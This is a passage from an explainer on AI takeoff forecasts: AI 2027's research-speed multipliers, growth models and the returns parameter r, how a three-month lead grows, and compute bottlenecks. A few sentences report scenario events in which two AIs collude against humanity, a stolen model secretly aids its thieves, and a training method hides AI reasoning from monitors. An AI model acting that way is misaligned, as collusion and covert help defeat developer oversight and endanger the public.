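Researchers at leading labs probably depend on compute more than the people in these polls. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the 60% to 40%, and extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, which gave 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency makes research about seven times as fast. (The formula they used actually gives 26%, which would make it almost eight.) They then adjusted the seven for the other differences between the copies and a superhuman AI researcher:

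| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Copies of the staff, each 30 times as fast | 7 |
| 30 times as many of them | 3 (1.5 to 6) |
| All as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) |
| Less variety, because they are mostly copies of one another | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Total | 26 (8 to 139) |

The factors for numbers and variety are guesses. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already have a mix of people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

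The remaining estimate uses another report's survey about a similar situation. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast overall progress would be if their company had 30 AI copies of each person there, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because about half of overall progress comes from more training compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. The result was 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

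They settled on 25, and were surprised that their two estimates, 26 and 24, were so close. But both include a factor of 2.5 for the difference in quality, which came from the same eight friends. Without that factor, both estimates come to about 10, so they still agree.

The five employees also answered questions about individual effects, such as finding bugs before an experiment starts. Multiplying those answers typically gave a speed-up of about 14, whereas their direct answers averaged 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own list produced a speed-up of 417, although they found 25 believable. Breaking the question into parts seems to inflate the total. The coder's fivefold speed-up comes entirely from such a breakdown, which is a reason to suspect that it is too high, although the benefits missing from the list might make up for it.

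### Multipliers beyond the best humans

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 come from extrapolating differences between human researchers to AI that is better than any person. The eight friends estimated that research taste alone would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a further factor of about 18 for the last step, but they lowered it to 8 because returns probably diminish, which gives 2,000.

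This only works if AI can become much better at research than the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that it can, because the best researchers seem far better than very good ones, with no sign of a limit near the top. It would be a coincidence if the best person alive were as good as any mind could be. They guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments.

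The argument makes it very likely that abilities above the human level are possible, but it gives little basis for estimating how far above they can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their reasoning highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

Apart from the Twitter poll, the forecast's survey evidence comes from at most 19 people. It informs the estimates of how much having less compute would slow progress and how much having better researchers would speed it up. The forecasters relied on their own judgement for the years humans would need without AI help, the speed-up from the coder, and the room for improvement above the human range.

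### Turning research years into months

The multiplier rises gradually from 5 as the project's AI improves, reaching 25 when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so the multiplier grows by the same factor for each equal share of the research completed. Halfway through the research needed to go from 5 to 25, it is about 11.

If a step takes h human-only years, and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ during it, then

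calendar time = h × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

For the first step this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calculated time | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
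| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The published 0.3 years for the first step is shorter than the calculated time because it includes the 15% chance that the step takes no time. The calculated times add up to about ten months, while the published dates are 13 months apart. They differ because the medians of skewed distributions do not generally add up to the median of the total. In the simulation, any one step can take decades, which makes the total longer.

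Each step would take humans almost five times as long as the one before. With AI, each step still takes less time than the one before, because the average multiplier grows even faster, from about 10 in the first step to 64 in the second and almost 600 in the third. If the multiplier grew only fivefold each time, every step would take about as long as the first, and progress would not accelerate. Growth models represent this balance between better researchers and harder problems with a returns parameter, r.

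The simulation varied the human-only years but not the multipliers. Its 80% interval for the second step runs from two weeks to 56 years, and including uncertainty about the multipliers would widen it. The simulation also left out growth in compute, and including that would shorten takeoff.

FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, with an interval from 0 to 2.1. For the second step, three gave a median of one year if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.1, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years. The disagreement is about how much AI would speed up the research. FutureSearch's median for the time humans alone would need was 11.5 years, well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Doing 11.5 years of research in one year implies an average multiplier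 of about 12, compared with about 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### A follower three months behind

Kokotajlo and Lifland give medians from which one can calculate how far apart two projects would be, though they do not do so themselves. If a follower stays exactly three months behind the leader on the same path, the gap is the leader's last three months of research. This gap can be measured in research years, where one research year is what the leading project's human staff would achieve in a year without AI.

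Before the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier is below 5, so three months of progress equal at most 1.25 research years. The last three months before superintelligence equal 106 research years, with 95 from the whole of the last step and 11 from the final month or so of the step before it.

| Leader reaches | Gap in research years | Where the follower is |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | At most 1.25 | Just short of a superhuman coder |
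| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.1 | About a fifth of the way from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 18 | Just past superhuman AI researcher |
| Superintelligence | 106 | Over two fifths of the way from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher |

The gap in research done grows about 85-fold while the lead stays at three months. The gap in ability grows less, because later research years achieve less. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula, ability depends on how many times the total research done has doubled. Their figures put the leader's total at about 11 research years when it has a superhuman coder and 129 when it has superintelligence, and the follower's at about 10 and 23 at the same moments. The leader's advantage therefore grows about 14-fold, from a sixth of a doubling to two and a half doublings.

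Even so, the follower's AI is already better than the best human researcher when the leader reaches superintelligence.

These figures depend heavily on the multipliers. The next table keeps the human-only years and changes only how much AI speeds up research.

| Multipliers at the four milestones | Length of takeoff | Gap at superhuman coder (at most) | Gap at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
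| 5, 25, 250, 2,000 (published) | 10 months | 1.25 research years | 106 research years |
| 2.5, 12.5, 125, 1,000 (half as large) | 1.7 years | 0.6 | 85 |
| 5, 25, 25, 25 (no rise after the superhuman AI researcher) | 5 years | 1.25 | 6.3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (no rise at all) | 24 years | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Halving every multiplier has little effect on the gap, because the leader still does most of the last step's research in its last three months. The gap shrinks a lot only if the multiplier stops rising early. An enormous gap therefore depends on AI that is far better than the best human researchers and speeds up research hundreds of times, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

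FutureSearch's figures also give a smaller gap. At an average multiplier of 12, three months during the second step are worth about three research years. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, the leader does about 18 research years of work in the last three months of that step.

Lifland has since come to expect a slower takeoff. He told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. Part of the extra time comes from measuring from an earlier point, because the automated coder is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder.

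### The leader and its rivals in the scenario

AI 2027 has one clear leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Other companies start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, mainly because China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The thieves use an insider's access to copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours. DeepCent then uses Agent-2 to speed up its own research.

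By August, DeepCent is only two months behind. Its multiplier is 10, the level OpenBrain reached in June, and OpenBrain's is now 25. DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace because it has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. OpenBrain has also made another such theft much harder, and American security services catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. From then on, DeepCent has to train its own models.

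In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks in months while the gap in research progress grows. In 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is between 1.5 and 2, so a six-month lead is worth at most one research year. In the two months before August 2027, the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead is worth between 1.7 and 4.2 research years. The theft cuts DeepCent's delay by two thirds, but the pace of OpenBrain's research rises at least fivefold.

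AI 2027 has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it keeps racing. In the racing ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November. Its AI is only "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, while OpenBrain's is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. The two AIs, neither of which shares its developers' goals, make a deal with each other at humanity's expense, and OpenBrain's AI does not use its advantage to defeat DeepCent's.

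AI 2027 has a single leading company partly because of when it was written. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI was probably ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but revising the scenario to match would have affected the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and says the team could probably have foreseen it if they had guessed that no single company would have most of the compute. He thinks OpenAI had been ahead mainly because it was the first to use much more compute than its rivals.

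According to Lifland, close competition between AI companies would probably lead them to release their best models sooner, so the public would have a better idea of what AI could do. Power would also be less concentrated, because several organisations with strong AI could check one another. But companies that distrusted each other might race harder, and a government could still favour one company and help it crush rivals whose AI was almost as good.

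He also suspects that a close race might not stay close. In a fast takeoff, a two-month lead would mean having much better AI, which the leader could use to gain other advantages. For example, chips would be worth much more to a company with better AI to run on them, so the leader might widen the gap by buying chips from its rivals, if they were willing to sell.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race, in which OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind at the start of 2027. By August both are falling further behind. Elaris has more compute than OpenBrain, but for months it avoids a more efficient training method that makes its AI's reasoning harder to monitor. The two competitors discuss merging to reach superintelligence first, and they complete the merger in October.

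China steals OpenBrain's best model twice in this version. The second time, the model secretly helps the thieves, and by November China is ahead of the United States. The one-month lead grows while research accelerates, but theft reverses it.

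## Growth models of self-accelerating AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the AI 2027 takeoff forecast from guesses about how long each step would take human researchers. Many other forecasters use growth models, which economists developed to relate research effort to technological progress. They use these models to work out whether successive improvements in AI will come faster or slower. If improvements come faster, a three-month lead produces a growing capability gap, but if they come slower, the gap can shrink even while the lead stays the same.

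### Faster research and harder ideas

Most of these models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of software = constant × E^λ ÷ S^β

S is the quality of the software, measured by how much a project can do with a given stock of chips. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles progress, because people duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, doubling the quality of the software doubles the work needed to improve it by another 1%.

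Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent speed-up in research gives only a temporary speed-up in progress. Suppose a project's staff grows steadily, its software improves threefold a year, and AI then permanently doubles the speed of its research. If λ and β are both 1, the rate of software progress doubles at first, then falls to 1.4 times the old rate after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the project has used up the easier ideas sooner. Its AI R&D progress multiplier stays at 2 throughout. The project ends up about seven and a half months ahead of its old path and gains nothing further.

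Lifland and Jurkovic overlooked this in their forecast for the superhuman coder, and the AI Futures Project corrected it in December 2025. The correction and lower estimates of how much early AI speeds up research moved the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Three other changes added about a year each: new estimates of the trend in AI's coding ability, slower growth in chips and staff, and accounting for scarce experiment compute.

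Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if the multiplier rises faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The returns parameter r

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λ − β)

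Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so growth speeds up if r is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

To see why, suppose a project has done 100 units of research in its history and does another 100. The next doubling takes 200 units, twice as much work. Whether it takes longer depends on how much the workforce has grown. The table assumes λ is 1.

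| r | Growth in software, and so in AI researchers | Time for the next doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 4 times | Half as long |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could become in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

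The λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles progress. In most growth models, λ can't exceed 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it does.

### Why estimates of r differ

Forecasters estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software by the past growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition and every 8 months for language models, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality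 halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for language models.

If research effort doubles every nine months, a six-month doubling time for software gives an r of 1.5. A 14-month doubling time gives 0.64, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 2.5. Uncertainty about software's doubling time alone can therefore change the predicted outcome from fading progress to strong acceleration.

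Research effort is also hard to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, counted the people who published papers in each of three fields. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and their 90% intervals together span about 0.4 to 3.2. The count would be misleading if work in neighbouring fields contributed to progress and grew at a different rate.

Chan and colleagues give several other reasons why the past may be a poor guide. The number of chips grew quickly while researchers made these software gains, and some of the gains may not have been possible without the added chips. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Treating better AI as equivalent to more AI also ignores that a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of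 mediocre ones could. Both omissions would make estimates of r too low.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses the last problem by replacing r with two numbers, one for efficiency and one for capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per chip on the tasks it has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Both numbers therefore have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

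Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is usually the lower of the two, and the speed of recent efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Progress keeps accelerating in 85% of simulations in the fifth where recent efficiency progress is fastest, and in none in the fifth where it is slowest.

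These numbers count only the compute that runs AI researchers. They leave out the compute needed for experiments, which could lower the chances.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model, whose three-year takeoff is one of the standard definitions, covers the years before AI does all the research. It divides AI research and chip design into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, which speeds up the development of better software and chips. These raise effective compute further, so AI can take over more tasks.

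With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive work in about 2040. Compute and software have both grown faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project says that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, models automation similarly but includes the rest of the economy. As AI does more work, output rises, and investors put some of the extra output into chips and research. With its median inputs, GATE projects 2034 as the year when AI can do nearly everything people do. Neither model is claimed to work well for the period after AI has taken over research entirely, when the largest capability gaps might open.

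### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) covers that later period. The simulations begin when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more chips and never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. The results depend mainly on three inputs.

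| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| r when the simulation begins | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past software progress and research effort, adjusted for limited compute and for AI becoming smarter |
| Room for improvement | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | About 4 to learn as efficiently as people do, plus guesses about what lies beyond |

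Software can't improve forever, so Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. The median r of 1.2 would fall to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress would then stop accelerating. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate for about the first 1.7 and slow down for the rest. If r starts at 2, progress would accelerate for half of the way, and if it starts at 3.6, for almost three quarters. Forethought acknowledges that its rule for how r falls could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

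The simulations give these approximate probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 60% | 40% |
| Ten years or more | 20% | 10% |

The recent pace of AI progress includes gains from more chips. Forethought attributes about half of recent progress to software, so a company that adds no chips would need about six years of software progress at the recent rate to match three years of overall progress.

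The smaller of these jumps does not require an r above 1. Software progress that is eight times as fast makes overall progress four times as fast. A year at that pace, without further acceleration, would deliver four years of progress. Ten years of progress in one year would usually require both an r well above 1 and a distant limit. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

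It is less clear how much better the AI would be after three years of progress. Forethought says that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so three years would bring a thousandfold increase. But it also assumes that software alone doubles every three months, and six years at that rate would bring about a 17-million-fold increase. It cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

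Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff is near the fast end of these results. By a rough calculation, Forethought gives about a 20% chance of even faster progress.

### Time and coordination

In the simplest growth models, any r above 1 leads to infinite progress in a finite time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI research proceeds in rounds, because an AI has to find an improvement and the project has to apply it before the next AI can build on it. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each makes a finite improvement, so total progress over that period is finite.

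Progress can still accelerate greatly. If each round adds the square of the current level, a project that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A follower one round behind is at half the leader's level when the leader reaches 2, and at 1/43 of it when the leader reaches 1,806. Ord expects such feedback to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which could make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

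Extra researchers might also help less when their work can't be done in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they need to test one change before they can design the next. AI projects would need better ways to divide and combine the work of millions of AI researchers.

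If these methods improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If they improve more slowly, progress might accelerate less or settle at a higher but steady rate, even if r is above 1. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast such methods improve. The problem might matter less if AI researchers also became better at choosing what to work on.

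### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has three stages and gives research taste a central role. Unlike the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, it allows the AI project it models to keep getting more chips during takeoff.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a project's coding. The December version estimates how much effective compute this takes by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a level that would correspond to an automated coder. Research speeds up as AI takes over more coding tasks, but the benefit of faster coding diminishes because the project still needs compute for experiments.

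In the second stage, AI's research taste rises until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the model, experiments chosen by the best researcher are worth 3.7 times as much as those chosen by the median one. AI first replaces the people with the worst taste, so average taste improves slowly at first, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. How long the stage lasts depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is fully automated, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding has sped up research.

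The third stage starts when AI can do all the research and people no longer contribute. It continues through superintelligence towards the limits of what any intelligence could do. Further improvements in coding add little by then, so a fast takeoff usually depends on research taste improving quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

Two parameters determine whether it does:

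- **m** is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles.
- **β** is the number of times research effort has to double, when software doubles, to keep software growing at the same rate.

If coding and chips stay the same, research effort rises only when taste improves. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(m − β), and progress accelerates if m > β. This is the same condition as r > 1, with better taste in place of more researchers.

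Lifland's median values in December were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these values, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. Each time software doubles, taste becomes 1.19 times as good, but further progress takes 1.24 times as much effort, so software grows about 4% more slowly than before. Taste doubles after about four doublings of software, and each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. If m were 0.4 instead, each doubling of taste would take about 14% less time than the last.

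Both parameters are very uncertain. In 38% of simulations m exceeds β, and in 17% progress accelerates at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. The new model gives a slower median takeoff mainly because it assumes AI's taste improves more slowly. The AI Futures Project based that assumption on how quickly AI had gone from the level of a poor human performer to that of an excellent one in other skills.

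| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. This help would take longer to have an effect than better software would, but it could matter within three years. AI projects could also switch to kinds of research that need less compute. By the time he spoke to AXRP, Lifland's median estimate was two years.

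### Updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project has since revised its timelines and takeoff forecasts. In its first update of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

In the middle of the year, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up human programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He expected the automated coder to correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. As a multiple of their speed without AI, the extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Both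 methods gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method.

The same update changed the takeoff forecast in two opposing ways. One change was to include the time a project needs to retrain its AI before it can use a better training method. This slows takeoff in the model and makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about rounds would suggest.

The other change speeds up takeoff. Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, suggested that taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed. On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts. Lifland raised his estimate of AI's rate of taste improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. He also raised his ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else in the December calculation changed, m would rise from 0.248 to about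 0.29, still slightly below β.

Kokotajlo uses a rate of 3 and the same ratio of 4. With Lifland's β, that would make m about 0.38, which is high enough for better taste alone to accelerate progress. The two forecasters fall on opposite sides of the condition because of a modest difference in one input, and the evidence for that input is still very new.

All these forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not agreed to delay it by ten years. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast.

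### A simpler model as a check

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some of which strongly affect its forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing one assumption about the time-horizon trend could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an eight-parameter model to find out which conclusions hold in a simpler model. It doesn't use time horizons or model research taste separately.

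In this model, AI does a growing share f of the research tasks, but never quite all of them. People concentrate on the rest, so the effective amount of labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Effective labour doubles when AI does half the tasks and is 100 times as large when AI does 99% of them. Research speeds up by much less, because labour is only one input. With a labour exponent of 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 2.5 times as fast on the same chips.

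The median date for 99% automation is 2032. It depends most on β and on how much better AI has to become to take over more of the tasks, while the other parameters have modest effects. Even with a β of 0.9, near the top of METR's range, the median moves only to 2034. The forecast of extensive automation of AI research by the mid-2030s therefore doesn't depend on the details of the AI Futures Model, although both models share assumptions about growth in chips and software.

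METR's model is much less informative about takeoff because it leaves out AI that is better than the best human researchers. In most simulations, software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Gains of this size require little or no acceleration, because METR assumes software was already improving fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and nine years at that rate would make it about two million times as efficient. Automation in this model mostly keeps progress going as ideas get harder to find.

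### What a three-month lead is worth

Each of these models can be used to calculate how much progress a leader makes in the three months before a follower reaches the leader's starting point, although none of them represents two competing projects. The table assumes that both projects follow the same path.

| Model and outcome | Progress in three months |
|---|---|
| Davidson: takeoff lasts three years | A twelfth of takeoff, on average |
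| Forethought: three years of progress in one | 9 months of progress at the recent pace |
| Forethought: ten years of progress in one | 2.5 years at the recent pace |
| Forethought: ten years of progress in four months | 7.5 years at the recent pace |
| Chan and colleagues: progress has just become ten times as fast | About 17 months of software progress at today's pace |
| AI Futures Model: superintelligence one year after the automated coder | A quarter of takeoff, on average |
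| AI Futures Model: superintelligence after two years | An eighth of takeoff, on average |
| METR: software progress until 2035 | 1.5 to 3.5 months of software progress at today's pace |

In Chan and colleagues' model, a three-month lead is equivalent to 17 months of progress at today's pace. Progress is ten times as fast as today by the end of those three months, but the lead is worth less than 30 months because progress was slower earlier. The leader's software is then about 14 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with 1.6 times for a three-month lead at today's pace. GATE is harder to apply to two labs because much of its growth comes from investment across the whole economy.

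In Forethought's model, the capability gap between two projects can start to shrink long before either reaches the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, progress is fastest a sixth of the way to those limits and slows from then on. If the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the gap is largest shortly after progress peaks, so the leader would have to use its advantage fairly early.

The AI Futures Model can produce a much larger and more lasting capability gap if m exceeds β, while in METR's model a fixed lead gives about the same gap in 2035 as it does today. The most important difference between the models is how they treat research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. If AI becomes far better at this than people, a three-month lead could separate two very different levels of AI, but if AI mainly adds more and faster workers to do the same research, that lead might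 never amount to much more than a year of ordinary progress.

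## Whether experiment compute limits the speed-up

In most growth models of takeoff, research accelerates as the number of AI researchers grows. Sceptics object that researchers also have to test their ideas on chips, and the supply of chips grows much more slowly. Better software gives a project more AI researchers straight away, but the project has to buy more chips. At the largest scale, that requires new data centres and chip factories, which take several years to build according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

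Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the objection as a dialogue. A supporter of fast takeoff replies to the sceptic that AI could plan experiments so well that progress would be very fast on the same chips. The sceptic answers that a project can make this gain only once. After AI has made experiments as efficient as possible, each new idea will still take more experiments than the last, so progress will slow unless the project gets more chips.

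### Labour and compute in one formula

A production function is a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Here the output is research effort, E, and the inputs are labour, L, which includes human and AI researchers, and experiment compute, K. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

E = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much compute matters. If it is 0.5, doubling either input multiplies research effort by 1.4. More labour always helps, although each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

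The CES function ("constant elasticity of substitution") is more general:

E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements. The labour term then shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

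Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, γ is 0.5, and labour rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, research becomes 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. Under CES with ρ = −0.4, it becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 100^−0.4)^−2.5 = 3.9 times as fast. The table shows what happens if labour keeps growing.

| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | CES, ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | CES, ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
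|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The formulas differ much less at first than later. If γ were two thirds instead of a half, even Cobb-Douglas would give only a 4.6-fold speed-up for a 100-fold rise in labour. A modest early speed-up would therefore not show whether the speed-up has a ceiling.

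The AI 2027 takeoff forecast implicitly uses Cobb-Douglas at one point, where Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenth of the compute would slow researchers to 40% of their pace. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.4. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, researchers who worked 30 times as fast would make about three times as much progress, rather than seven.

The choice of formula also changes the condition for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive three cases, which one can restate in terms of the returns parameter r:

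- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If σ equals 1, progress accelerates when (1 − γ) × r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an intelligence explosion without any AI.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates γ from OpenAI's spending. In a competitive market, the share of its budget a company spends on an input should equal that input's weight in the formula. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Under Cobb-Douglas, r then has to exceed 3. This correction lowers their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

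### Erdil and Barnett's case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. They accept that such an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only effort. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that effort can only partly replace those data.

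They admit that their evidence is weak. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They also cite an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, acceleration would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Finally, programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the work of research without causing an explosion.

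Another possible explanation for the first point is that investors' money paid for both more chips and more researchers. The last point is dated, since Erdil and Barnett wrote before AI was writing most of the leading labs' code.

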